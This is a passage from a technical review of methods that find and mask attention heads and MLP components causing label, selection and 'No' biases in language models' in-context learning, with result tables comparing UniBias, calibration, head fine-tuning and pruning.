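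The search needs less careful tuning than its six thresholds might suggest. On SST-2, 80 combinations of the MLP thresholds produced only four different sets of vectors. Performance levelled off at about 20 examples per class, and on SST-2 much smaller support sets still gave a clear improvement.

The objective doesn't use accuracy. The support set's labels only ensure that each class has the same number of examples, and Zhou and colleagues found that about 40 unlabelled examples per class worked comparably well. They recommend using unlabelled examples only for balanced datasets. If 80% of the queries are positive, for example, and an unbiased model gives positive reviews log-odds of +2 and negative ones −2, the average is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = +1.2. A search for balance would count this average as bias and shift everything down by 1.2, so a mildly positive review with log-odds of +1.0 would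 move to −0.2 and be labelled negative.

A labelled support set avoids this mistake because it is balanced by construction. But the resulting classifier treats the two labels as equally common. If 80% of future queries are positive, it leaves out the adjustment of about 1.4 in log-odds that Bayes' rule gives in favor of the positive label.

Even when the classes are equally common, balance is only a rough guide to accuracy. If an accurate model is very confident about positive reviews and only slightly confident about negative ones, its average log-odds are positive, and removing that average can make it misclassify borderline positive reviews. The objective also uses only averages, so it doesn't show whether a mask has removed information about the query, as masking the third head in the table would.

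### Results on twelve datasets

Zhou and colleagues tested UniBias on four sentiment datasets (SST-2, SST-5, CR and MR), two topic datasets (AGNews and TREC), two on how one sentence relates to another (MNLI and RTE), one on word meanings (WiC) and three on reasoning or knowledge (COPA, ARC and MMLU). The prompts had one demonstration per class, and each result is an average over five sets of demonstrations.

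The UniBias paper compares its method with contextual calibration, domain-context calibration (Fei and colleagues' method, which uses random words from the task) and prototypical calibration, which clusters the model's output probabilities and assigns a label to each cluster. UniBias raised average accuracy from 67.07% to 70.46% on Llama-2-7B and from 72.54% to 75.51% on Llama-2-13B. The best calibration method reached 68.70% on the 7B model and 73.06% on the 13B model.

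These results are for Llama-2-7B and include runs in which the researchers masked only one kind of component. The calibration column shows the best result from the three methods on each dataset.

| Dataset | Original | Best calibration | MLP vectors masked | Heads masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.22 | 94.15 | 94.17 | 94.22 | 94.54 |
| SST-5 | 46.97 | 55.41 | 47.09 | 52.68 | 53.79 |
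| CR | 91.54 | 92.61 | 92.57 | 91.49 | 92.61 |
| MR | 89.37 | 92.35 | 91.78 | 92.61 | 92.19 |
| AGNews | 85.59 | 89.08 | 85.52 | 86.25 | 88.29 |
| TREC | 72.92 | 77.16 | 73.04 | 80.68 | 80.80 |
| MNLI | 53.83 | 53.36 | 54.59 | 52.83 | 54.97 |
| RTE | 66.21 | 65.49 | 67.33 | 66.55 | 67.65 |
| WiC | 50.00 | 57.11 | 50.88 | 52.76 | 53.71 |
| COPA | 67.60 | 67.80 | 69.20 | 68.50 | 69.00 |
| ARC | 51.90 | 53.10 | 51.92 | 53.00 | 53.10 |
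| MMLU | 41.73 | 43.72 | 42.62 | 44.67 | 44.83 |
| Average | 67.07 | 70.11 | 68.39 | 69.69 | 70.46 |

At least one calibration method beat UniBias on four datasets (SST-5, MR, AGNews and WiC) and tied with it on two. On Llama-2-13B, calibration again beat UniBias on four datasets, with TREC in place of WiC. UniBias slightly lowered the larger model's score on AGNews, from 89.14% to 88.68%.

UniBias's main advantage is that it rarely lowers accuracy. That drop on AGNews was its only one in 24 comparisons with the original models, whereas contextual calibration lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy on six of the twelve datasets. Prototypical calibration did well on SST-5 and WiC but lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ARC from 51.90% to 40.40%. Even with the best calibration method chosen for each dataset, Llama-2-7B would have averaged 70.11%, slightly less than with UniBias.

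The averages depend heavily on COPA, which has only 100 test questions. UniBias raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy on COPA from 67.5% to 83.2%, which is 44% of its total gain across the twelve datasets. The average gain on the other eleven is 1.8 percentage points. COPA also accounts for about two fifths of UniBias's lead over domain-context calibration on the smaller model.

The methods also use different data. UniBias uses 40 labelled examples for a two-class task and 120 for TREC, which has six classes. Contextual calibration needs no examples beyond those in the prompt, and domain-context calibration needs only unlabelled text. Prototypical calibration used 200 examples per class. Someone with 40 labelled reviews could also put a few more of them in the prompt. Ali and colleagues measured 92.0% on SST-2 for the unmodified Llama-2-7B with four demonstrations, though they used different prompts.

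### Which component the gains come from

On average, masking only MLP vectors raised accuracy by 1.3 points, masking only heads raised it by 2.6, and masking both raised it by 3.4. The gains varied widely between tasks. On TREC, masking heads gained 7.76 points, almost the whole improvement, while masking MLP vectors gained 0.12. SST-5, ARC and MMLU also benefited mainly from masking heads, while the gains on CR and RTE came mostly from masking MLP vectors. On MNLI, masking only heads lowered accuracy by a point.

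A plausible reason for the TREC result is that most of the bias there comes from the prompt. The original model's accuracy on TREC had a standard deviation of 12.42 points across the five sets of demonstrations, the largest of any dataset. Heads copy labels directly from the demonstrations, while the demonstrations affect MLP vectors only by changing the vectors' activations. Those activations could still matter, so this explanation needs a separate test. A first step would be to count how often the model predicted each question type under each mask.

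On SST-2, masking MLP vectors raised accuracy by 6.95 points, masking heads by 7.00, and masking both by only 7.32. Either mask alone gives almost the full gain, whereas the gains should roughly add up if the two kinds of component caused separate errors. This overlap would be expected if the model mainly has a single overall bias towards one label, which the search can cancel by removing whatever contributes to it. A successful mask is therefore weak evidence about where the bias came from. On AGNews, by contrast, the combined mask raised accuracy by 2.70 points, more than the sum of the changes from the separate masks (−0.07 and +0.66).

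### Sensitivity to the prompt

To test whether UniBias makes predictions more stable, Zhou and colleagues varied three features of Llama-2-7B's prompts. On SST-2 they changed the choice of demonstrations and the prompt format, and on AGNews, where four classes allow more orders, they changed the order of the demonstrations. The eight formats included different label words, such as "good" and "bad" or "Yes" and "No". The original model's accuracy varied by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the feature, but by less than 4 with UniBias.

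In the main tests, UniBias reduced the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 6.03 points to 0.62 on SST-2 and from 12.42 to 3.17 on TREC. On RTE it fell only from 7.30 to 6.44, and it rose slightly on three datasets where it was already low.

Calibration also makes predictions more stable. Averaged over the twelve datasets, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B was 3.2 points for the original model and 1.6 for both UniBias and domain-context calibration. On Llama-2-13B, UniBias was slightly more stable, at 1.8 points versus about 2.3 for domain-context calibration. Most of the added stability therefore doesn't seem to require changing the model's internals.

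UniBias normally identifies components separately for each prompt. A low variation across prompts therefore shows that the search keeps finding a mask that works, which is a weaker result than one mask working for every prompt. (Zhou and colleagues also tried masking one shared set of heads on several tasks.)

### When masking amounts to calibration

By design, UniBias looks for components whose label logits hardly change from query to query. If such a component acts only directly on the output, masking it is the same as subtracting a constant. Let $D(x)$ be the model's label log-odds for query $x$ and $d$ the total that the masked components contribute to them. Then

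$$D_{\text{masked}}(x) = D(x) - d$$

and the masked model predicts "Positive" when $D(x) > d$. Guo and Yuan describe every calibration method in their comparison by the same rule, "Positive" when $D(x) > c$. The methods differ only in how they choose $c$. (The final normalisation makes $d$ vary slightly with the query, so the match is close rather than exact.)

The same holds with more than two labels, where masking and calibration each subtract one constant per label.

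Batch calibration is the method most similar to UniBias. Both are meant to balance the model's average output over a set of real queries, but batch calibration can subtract any number, while UniBias can only subtract the contributions of the components it finds. If the average is +1.0 and the search finds two components that contribute +0.6 and +0.7, masking can subtract 0.6, 0.7 or 1.3, but not the 1.0 needed to balance the output.

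Zhou and colleagues did not compare UniBias with batch calibration, which is a serious gap because the two methods could have used the same support set. UniBias estimates the model's bias from real texts, while contextual calibration uses empty queries, which Guo and Yuan's results showed often give a poor estimate. UniBias may therefore have beaten contextual calibration because it used better data, with masking contributing little. All four methods brought Llama-2-7B to between 92% and 95% on SST-2, which also suggests that they were mostly correcting the same offset.

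Comparing the original and masked models, each at its best threshold, would show whether masking does more than shift the model's scores by a constant. A constant shift doesn't change the order of the queries from most to least positive, so if that is all masking does, the two models should be equally accurate. If the masked model is more accurate, masking has improved how well the model tells the classes apart. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy only at the ordinary threshold, so their results don't separate the two effects.

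In principle, masking can do more than calibration because later layers use a component's output. A constant addition to the residual stream can change where later heads attend or which neurons become active, and those changes can depend on the query. Removing the addition might restore information that the bias had suppressed, which no adjustment of the model's output could do. Masking could equally remove something that later layers rely on.

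This is a greater risk with heads than with MLP vectors. An MLP vector has a fixed direction, so if its activation is nearly constant, its whole output is too. For a head, the criteria apply only to the logits of the label words. The rest of its output, in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, may vary widely and contain information about the query that has no direct effect on any label. Masking the head deletes that information too. If the mask also applies at earlier positions, as an ordinary head mask does, it can change how the model processes the demonstrations, although the search covered only the last position.

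Components can also interact. When Gao and Gao removed the heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B that had no named role in their circuit, the margin fell by 0.36 with rare words as labels. The effects of removing the same heads one at a time summed to a drop of only 0.01. Assessing components individually, as UniBias does, can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of the effect of removing them together. The grid search partly addresses this by running the model with the full mask in place, but again it measures only the average logits.

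*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which uses UniBias as a baseline, notes that the method adds essentially no computation to a prediction once the masks are fixed. But subtracting a stored number also takes almost no computation, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Would UniBias flag a head that corrects recency bias?

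The search found the head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B that favours the last demonstration, so it can detect at least some causes of recency bias. It might also flag Gao and Gao's brakes, which cancel this bias. Neither study tested whether it does, so what follows is an inference from the formulas.

The demonstrations don't change during the search, so the last label is the same for every query. If it is "Positive", a head that opposes the last label always favours "Negative", and it meets the bias criterion just as a head with a fixed preference for "Negative" would. It also meets the low-variance criterion if its effect is about equally strong on every query. A head that works by copy suppression may not meet that criterion, because its effect is stronger when other heads promote the label more strongly.

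The relatedness criterion is the hardest to judge. A head that only lowers the logit of "Positive" has a negative sum and fails this criterion unless the threshold is also negative, while a head that raises "Negative" can pass. Gao and Gao measured how the brakes change the margin between the two labels, which doesn't show how each logit changes. They describe the brakes as writing against a label, which suggests that the brakes lower one label's logit rather than raise the other's. If so, the relatedness criterion would keep most of them from being masked, largely by accident. Their small effects may also keep them from being masked, since masking the strongest single brake in Qwen3-4B raised the margin by only 0.13.

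If a brake meets all three criteria, only the search for balance can still keep it from being masked. In a model with no other bias, masking the brakes would shift the average towards the last label, so the search should tend to leave them unmasked. This protection fails when the model has another bias in the same direction as the brakes.

Take the invented readers and brakes from the earlier example and add MLP vectors that always contribute −1.0, a label prior in favour of "Negative". When "Positive" comes last, the readers add +1.6 for a good review and +0.4 for a bad one, and the brakes add −1.4 and −0.6. When "Negative" comes last, the readers add −0.4 and −1.6, and the brakes add +0.6 and +1.4. The label log-odds are then:

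| Masked | "Positive" last, good review | "Positive" last, bad review | "Negative" last, good review | "Negative" last, bad review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| MLP vectors | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Brakes | +0.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.6 |

Suppose the search uses the prompt that ends in "Positive". Masking either the MLP vectors or the brakes brings the average to exactly zero and makes both predictions correct, so the balance objective scores the two masks equally. Masking the brakes even looks better, because it separates the reviews more widely. But if someone then swaps the demonstrations and keeps the mask, the model with masked brakes classifies every review as negative, while the model with masked MLP vectors still gets both right. Repeating the grid search whenever the demonstrations change avoids this failure but takes more compute.

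Running the search over several orders of the demonstrations would keep it from masking components that counteract recency bias, because their preference would change with the last label and average out. But the preference of a head that favours the last label would average out in the same way, so the search would no longer find the heads that cause recency bias.

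## Components that favour "No" or option A

Multiple-choice and yes-no questions list the possible answers in the prompt, so a model can copy one of them even without demonstrations:

```
Question: Which of these is coldest?
A. Steam  B. Ice  C. Tea  D. Lava
Answer:
```

In multiple-choice questions, the option letters serve as label words. Models often prefer one letter regardless of the question, which researchers call selection bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues studied this bias in 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). Llama-30B normally scored 53.1% on MMLU, but its accuracy rose to 68.2% when they put every correct answer under A and fell to 41.2% when they put every correct answer under D. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) still describes models that favour option A or the last option.

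### Letter or position

Option A normally comes first, so a model that favours it may be biased towards either the letter or the position. A bias towards the letter is a kind of label prior and would also affect a few-shot prompt that uses "A" as a label word. A bias towards the first position depends on a list of options, much as recency bias depends on the order of the demonstrations.

To separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the option letters, for example to B, D, A, C, and in another test removed them. They measured how much GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU depended on which option was correct. The standard deviation across options was 5.5 percentage points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from a preference for certain letters.

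The evidence is good for GPT-3.5 but more mixed for open models. Llama-30B still had a pronounced bias without letters. In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on MMLU and ARC, perhaps because the two preferences had partly cancelled. Removing the letters also changed the task. GPT-3.5 had to write out an option, and for the open models the researchers compared the likelihoods of whole options.

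Demonstrations can change which letter a model favours. Llama-30B was biased against C without demonstrations but towards it with five. A component that explains the bias without demonstrations may therefore not explain it in a few-shot prompt.

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, assumes that the bias and the model's belief about the answer simply add up:

$$\log P(\text{letter } i) = b_i + s_{o(i)} - \log Z$$

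Here $b_i$ is the bias for letter $i$, $s_{o(i)}$ is the model's score for the content of the option beside that letter, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. PriDe rotates the options so that each one appears beside each letter once. Averaged over the rotations, the content score is the same for every letter, so any remaining difference is bias. PriDe can estimate this bias from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and then remove it from the other answers. Since A always comes first in these prompts, $b_i$ combines the preferences for letter and position, which need to be separated to find the component responsible, though not to correct the answers.

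### GPT-2's preference for "A"

*Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) searched for components that favour option A in the four GPT-2 models, using questions with two to five options. The prompts contained no demonstrations, and the correct answer was never A. GPT-2 Large answered A at least 97.6% of the time in each of five datasets. The rate varied more in the other models, from 17% to 98% in GPT-2 XL. When random words replaced the questions and options, the four models still answered A 65 to 100% of the time, so the preference doesn't require meaningful content.

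Li and Gao applied the logit lens to each MLP layer's output at the last position and compared the logit of "A" with that of the correct letter. The layers that most favoured "A" were late in the model, such as the tenth of 12 in GPT-2 Small and the 35th of 36 in GPT-2 Large. The last one or two layers favoured the correct letter, but not by enough to change the answer. In the layers they had identified, they took the ten neurons with the largest product of activation size and MLP vector length, then kept those that favoured "A" by a logit difference of more than 4.

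One vector in GPT-2 Large met this test every time, and its highest-scoring words include "A" and "An". A vector in GPT-2 Medium favours "a", "an" and "another", and two in GPT-2 Small favour words that often begin a sentence, such as "The", "This" and "A". The article "A" and the option letter are the same token, so GPT-2's preference for option A may partly come from ordinary English. This can't explain selection bias in general, since GPT-3.5 leans towards C.

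Some of the selected vectors have no obvious connection to "A". For example, the top words of one vector in GPT-2 Large include "romeda" and "maxwell". The threshold may partly explain this, because the printed formula normalises each component separately before applying the output matrix. This discards the component's length, so the score reflects its direction but not how much it contributes to the logits.

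To remove the bias, Li and Gao edited one MLP vector $v$ at a time:

$$v \leftarrow v - e_{A} + 8\, e_{\text{correct}}$$

where $e_A$ and $e_{\text{correct}}$ are the output vectors of "A" and the correct letter. They tested the edit on questions that the model had answered with A, so accuracy started at zero. Editing one vector in GPT-2 Small raised it to 100% on all five datasets. But the formula seems to supply the answer. A model as weak as GPT-2 Small could hardly otherwise answer every science question in ARC. When Li and Gao reduced the factor from 8 to 2, accuracy on ARC fell to 1.3%, so subtracting "A" did very little by itself. A fairer test would only subtract "A" or mask the vector, and would include questions whose correct answer is A.

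Li and Gao also identified two heads in each model that favour "A". In their GPT-2 Small example, both heads attend more to "A" than to the correct letter. They swapped the attention to these two letters, which again requires knowing the answer. In GPT-2 Medium, one swap corrected 92% of the answers in a two-option task about names and 24% in ARC. In GPT-2 Small and Large, no swap corrected more than about 2% on any dataset. They conclude that MLPs matter more than heads, but the comparison is uneven because the MLP edit adds eight copies of the correct letter's output vector, while the swap only redistributes one head's existing attention.

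Besides the label prior for "A" in Llama-2-7B, Zhou and colleagues found a head that favours the first option. On ARC without demonstrations, it did so whichever option was correct, even when they changed the order of the options, so its preference follows position. Because A normally comes first, the head and the prior push the model towards the same answer. The test doesn't measure how much each contributes, but UniBias's gain on ARC came mainly from masking heads. Li and Gao concluded the opposite for GPT-2.

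The vectors that promote "A" could affect few-shot labels directly, since they work without a list of options. Demonstrations seem to weaken their influence, though. With one or two demonstrations, the GPT-2 models averaged 23 to 47% accuracy on the multiple-choice datasets. The heads can copy a different letter from any demonstration whose answer isn't "A".

### Heads that attend to "No"

Models can show a similar bias on yes-no questions. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024), Yu, Song and colleagues instructed models to answer "Yes" or "No", then asked them to check answers, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters generally rejected too many correct answers. On maths problems, Mistral-7B accepted only 16% of the correct answers.

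To find heads that might cause this, Yu and colleagues defined the negative attention score, which measures how much more a head attends to "No" than to "Yes" in the instruction:

$$\text{NAS}^{l,h} = \sum_i \left(A_{i,\text{Yes}}^{l,h} + A_{i,\text{No}}^{l,h}\right) \log \frac{A_{i,\text{No}}^{l,h}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}^{l,h}}$$

The sum runs over the positions after the instruction, and $A_{i,\text{No}}$ is the attention from position $i$ to the word "No". If a head gives "No" 0.3 of its attention at some position and "Yes" 0.1, that position adds 0.4 × log 3, or about 0.44, to the sum. Reversing the weights changes this to −0.44. Weights of 0.03 and 0.01 have the same relative preference but add only 0.04.

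For each question, they took the 200 heads with the highest scores. They kept heads that appeared in at least 90% of these lists, then selected the 100 with the highest average scores. The sets from factual, mathematical and logical questions shared 74 to 80% of their heads, which suggests that the preference for "No" depends little on the question, though the instruction was the same each time, which probably explains some of the overlap. The total score over all heads correlated with the model's confidence in "No", with coefficients of 0.36 to 0.63. In a regression that also included confidence in "Yes", this relationship was no longer significant for Llama-3.

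A head can score highly without promoting "No", since some heads suppress the word they attend to. "No" also came after "Yes" in all of the instructions, so a head that favours the later of two words would score highly. Asking for "No or Yes" would help show whether a head favours "No" or the later word.

### Training the heads to attend less to "No"

Yu and colleagues reduced the negative attention scores by fine-tuning up to 30 heads. They chose factual questions that the model could answer from memory and asked it to check the correct answer. They then trained the query and key matrices of one head at a time on the cases where the model had wrongly answered "No". Since the target was always "Yes", they guarded against creating the opposite bias by undoing updates that raised the negative attention score and stopping when the total fell below its lowest value on questions the model had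 correctly answered "Yes".

The models accepted more correct answers in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy rose in 14 of them, and the average change over all 20 was about one percentage point. In the tests below, half of the proposed answers were correct. The shares of "Yes" answers in the last column are calculated from the precision and recall that Yu and colleagues report.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Share of "Yes" answers |
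|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, facts | 72.0% → 75.7% | 55.5% → 68.3% | 32% → 42% |
| Mistral-7B, facts | 64.9% → 70.7% | 41.6% → 59.4% | 25% → 37% |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 53.7% → 54.5% | 33.6% → 83.8% | 29% → 79% |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 50.1% → 51.2% | 16.3% → 78.2% | 16% → 77% |

On factual questions, the models became more accurate and better balanced. On maths problems, accuracy stayed near chance and a bias towards "No" became a bias towards "Yes". Yu and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Mistral's F1 score on maths rose from 0.25 to 0.62, but a model that always answered "Yes" would score 0.67.

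Demonstrations can produce the same reversal without any training. With four demonstrations, the original Mistral accepted 76% of correct maths answers, and about 70% of all its answers were "Yes". Fine-tuning the heads to correct the bias measured without demonstrations raised the share of "Yes" answers to about 85%, which made the few-shot bias worse.

The negative attention score requires an instruction that lists both answers. A few-shot version would have to add up attention to the label words in the demonstrations, so it would also depend on how often and where each label occurs.

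### When models default to "No"

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the bias depends on what the model knows. They sorted questions by whether each model had the right knowledge, wrong knowledge or none. They then asked each question in two forms, one requiring "Yes" or "No" and one offering a choice between two statements. For each form, let $\Delta$ be accuracy when the correct answer is negative minus accuracy when it is positive. Their bias score is

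$$\text{NBS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes-no}} - \Delta_{\text{choice}}\right)$$

A positive score means that models give more negative answers to yes-no questions than when they choose between statements. When the models lacked the relevant knowledge, the score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The bias was weaker when they had knowledge, even if that knowledge was wrong. Song and colleagues conclude that models use "No" as a shortcut when they lack the relevant knowledge.

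The negative attention score doesn't consistently reflect this difference. In one model, the average score per token rose from 0.69 on questions where the model had the right knowledge to 0.98 on questions where it had none. In the model with the highest scores, it fell slightly, from 5.88 to 5.71. The heads could still contribute to the bias in that model, because a constant push towards "No" would decide more answers when the rest of the model provides little evidence either way.

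Giving the models a relevant passage reduced the bias, and adding an "I don't know" option also reduced it in most cases. However, with that option, Qwen2.5-7B lost 60% of its correct "No" answers to questions it had the knowledge to answer. Asking models to reason step by step usually increased the bias.

In all models except Mistral, replacing the plain yes-no question with "(A) Yes (B) No" usually reduced the preference for negative answers. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that having to write the word "No" contributes to the bias. If "Yes" was always option A, as in their example, a preference for "A" could also explain the result.

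### Pruning the output matrix

In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) set some rows of the model's output matrix to zero. Each row, which they call a node, holds the weights from one coordinate of the final residual stream to every word, so zeroing it makes the model ignore that coordinate. They zeroed 32 rows in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and 128 in Bloomz-7B.

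To choose the rows, they asked each of 32 questions with its options in different orders. They averaged the final vectors from the orders that the model got wrong and subtracted the average from those it got right. Since the content stays the same, they treat the difference as the effect of selection bias. Averaging over the questions gives a vector $b$, and each row $i$ of the matrix $W$ gets the score

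$$b_i \sum_j W_{ij}$$

where $j$ runs over the whole vocabulary. They removed the rows with the highest scores. As printed, this is a poor measure of a preference between letters. A row that raises "A" and lowers "D" equally adds nothing to the sum, although it changes which letter wins. A row that raises every word equally can score highly, although the softmax cancels its effect.

Choi and colleagues also tested adding an "I don't know" option to the prompt and then choosing the most likely of the other options. Accuracy on ARC was:

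| Model | Original | Rows pruned | Option added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 56.7% | 60.7% | 65.3% |
| Bloomz-7B | 43.9% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 69.5% |

Adding an option helped each model more than pruning did, and pruning barely changed Mistral on any of the three datasets. The scoring method may also have caused some of the bias. It added the logits of "A" with and without a leading space, which multiplies the two tokens' probabilities instead of adding them. In a test that used only the model's written answer, the unmodified Llama-3 scored 65.7% on ARC, about the same as with both fixes above.

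Pruned rows stay pruned whether or not the prompt lists options, so the method could also affect ordinary few-shot labels. Choi and colleagues tested only lettered options. Their demonstrations were unusual because they were three reorderings of a single solved question, which show the model that the correct answer can have different letters. These demonstrations alone raised Llama-3's accuracy on ARC from 52.3% to 62.2%, and adding both fixes raised it to 70.0%. With such demonstrations in place, pruning alone raised Bloomz's accuracy from 39.9% to 42.8% on ARC and from 30.4% to 30.7% on a revised version of MMLU.

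## How far the fixes carry over and what the ablations show

If particular components cause a bias, masking them should also reduce it on new prompts and tasks. UniBias normally repeats its search for every prompt, so its main results don't test this, but Zhou and colleagues also tried using the same mask across tasks.

### One mask for six tasks

Zhou and colleagues masked the same eight attention heads in Llama-2-7B on six datasets, choosing heads that their search had often flagged as biased. Two of the heads are in layer 16, two in layer 18, three in layer 19 and one in layer 25. One of the layer 16 heads, head 29, favours the last demonstration. The fixed mask contains no MLP vectors, so the fairest comparison is with the version of UniBias that masks only heads.

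| Dataset | Original | Fixed mask of eight heads | UniBias, heads only | Full UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.22 | 94.32 | 94.22 | 94.54 |
| MMLU | 41.73 | 44.20 | 44.67 | 44.83 |
| COPA | 67.60 | 68.00 | 68.50 | 69.00 |
| RTE | 66.21 | 67.37 | 66.55 | 67.65 |
| MR | 89.37 | 92.43 | 92.61 | 92.19 |
| TREC | 72.92 | 77.60 | 80.68 | 80.80 |
| Average | 70.84 | 73.98 | 74.54 | 74.84 |

The fixed mask achieved 79% of full UniBias's average gain and 85% of the gain from masking only heads. It trails the heads-only version almost entirely because of TREC. The fixed mask also beat contextual calibration and domain-context calibration on all six datasets, though sometimes by less than 0.2 points.

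A fixed mask is better evidence about causes than a new search for each prompt. The datasets use different label words, such as "positive" for reviews, "yes" for RTE and "A" for MMLU, so no single stored offset could correct them all. A head that favours the last label biases the model towards "positive" in one prompt and "no" in another, and masking the head removes the bias in both cases without the need to measure it. The mask also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the five sets of demonstrations, from 6.03 points to 0.60 on SST-2 and from 12.42 to 4.75 on TREC.

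The heads were probably not chosen independently of the test tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe the eight heads as frequently identified as biased, but don't say how often or on which datasets. Their published counts of flagged heads include MMLU, which is also a test task, and they had studied head 29 on SST-2. They mention no held-out tasks. The overlap probably improves the results only a little, because the search balances label logits and doesn't use accuracy. Still, SST-2 and MR both consist of film reviews and use the same template and label words, so the six datasets amount to about five different tasks. A cleaner test would choose the heads on some kinds of task and mask them on others.

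### Prompts, tasks and models

Other fixes also work beyond the task used to find them, as long as the model stays the same. Ali and colleagues chose copying neurons using a vowel-counting task, and removing those neurons improved performance on 18 other tasks. Halawi and colleagues chose false induction heads using a toy task and reduced the harm from wrong labels on 14 real datasets.

New label words are a harder test. Gao and Gao identified their heads on prompts with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", then switched to meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food" and replaced the outputs of all other heads. Only about a quarter of the demonstrations' effect on the margin survived in Qwen3-4B, and a little under half in SmolLM3 and Llama. Another search found 110 additional heads in Qwen that matter when the labels are meaningful. On prompts with arbitrary labels, these heads attended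 to the same places but had little effect.

Yu and Ananiadou's fixes for majority label bias and recency bias adjust twelve heads that they located using the labels "foo" and "bar". When the labels are "positive" and "negative", other heads may do much of the label reading, and the fixes would not adjust those heads.

Prompt length also matters. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking twenty label-reading heads clearly lowered the margin with twelve demonstrations, but the effect was too small to detect with six.

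The search procedure and a description of what the heads do can carry over to a different model, but a list of specific heads can't, because head 29 in layer 16 of one model doesn't correspond to the head with the same number in another. UniBias improved accuracy in four models, but it needed a new search in each. Gao and Gao counted a result as replicated if the same intervention had an effect in the same direction and intervening on random heads did not. By this standard, most of their account held in all three models, although the label-reading heads start at different depths, at layer 14 of 28 in Llama and layer 21 of 36 in Qwen.

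Masking the same kind of head can still have opposite effects in two models. When Gao and Gao masked the sixteen heads that detect repeated labels, the margin rose by 0.90 in SmolLM3 and fell by 0.39 in Llama, even though the repeat signal moved in the expected direction in both. They attribute the difference to other information these heads carry. A fix based on such heads would need testing in every new model.

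Most of the evidence comes from old models: GPT-2 (2019), GPT-J (2021), OPT and BLOOM (2022), and Llama-2 (2023). Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B are newer but small. In GPT-NeoX, one of the largest models in these masking experiments at 20 billion parameters, masking the late heads had no clear effect on accuracy. However, Gao and Gao report that the label-reading heads of a base model still serve that function after instruction tuning, which is encouraging for applying these results to chat models.

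### What masking induction heads costs

Since induction heads copy correct labels as well as wrong ones, masking them can also harm few-shot learning.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured how much performance drops when induction heads are masked in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head for induction on a repeated sequence of random tokens, then masked the top 1% or 3% by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. As a control, they masked random heads from the same layers.

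In some of the tasks, the model had to label strings of letters as patterned, such as "XHXH", or random. In others, it had to sort pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels were arbitrary words such as "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could learn them only from the demonstrations. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations, or twenty for the tasks with four labels:

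| Model and task | Nothing masked | Top 1% masked | Random 1% | Top 3% masked | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
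| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Masking about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads lowered performance on repeated letters by 31.6 points, nearly six times the drop from masking random heads. The drop was usually smaller in InternLM2-20B, but masking 3% of its heads still lowered performance on the pairs with four labels by 36 points.

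Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary classification datasets to measure how much the model gained from ten demonstrations compared with none, and how much of that gain disappeared after masking heads. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective, masking a chosen 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads removed 63.8% of the gain, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2, masking the chosen heads removed 113% of the gain, so the model did worse with ten demonstrations than with none. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, masking them had no more effect than masking random heads.

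One experiment tested whether the damage came from induction by leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This was often nearly as harmful as masking the heads in Llama-3-8B, and usually more harmful in InternLM2-20B. The second result may be due to softmax, which forces a blocked head to attend to other tokens, so the head keeps writing to the residual stream, possibly with misleading content. At the end of the prompt, the block covers all the demonstrations' labels, regardless of class. The experiment therefore shows that these heads' contribution depends on attending to labels, but it doesn't distinguish heads that match the query to similar inputs from heads that attend to every label alike.

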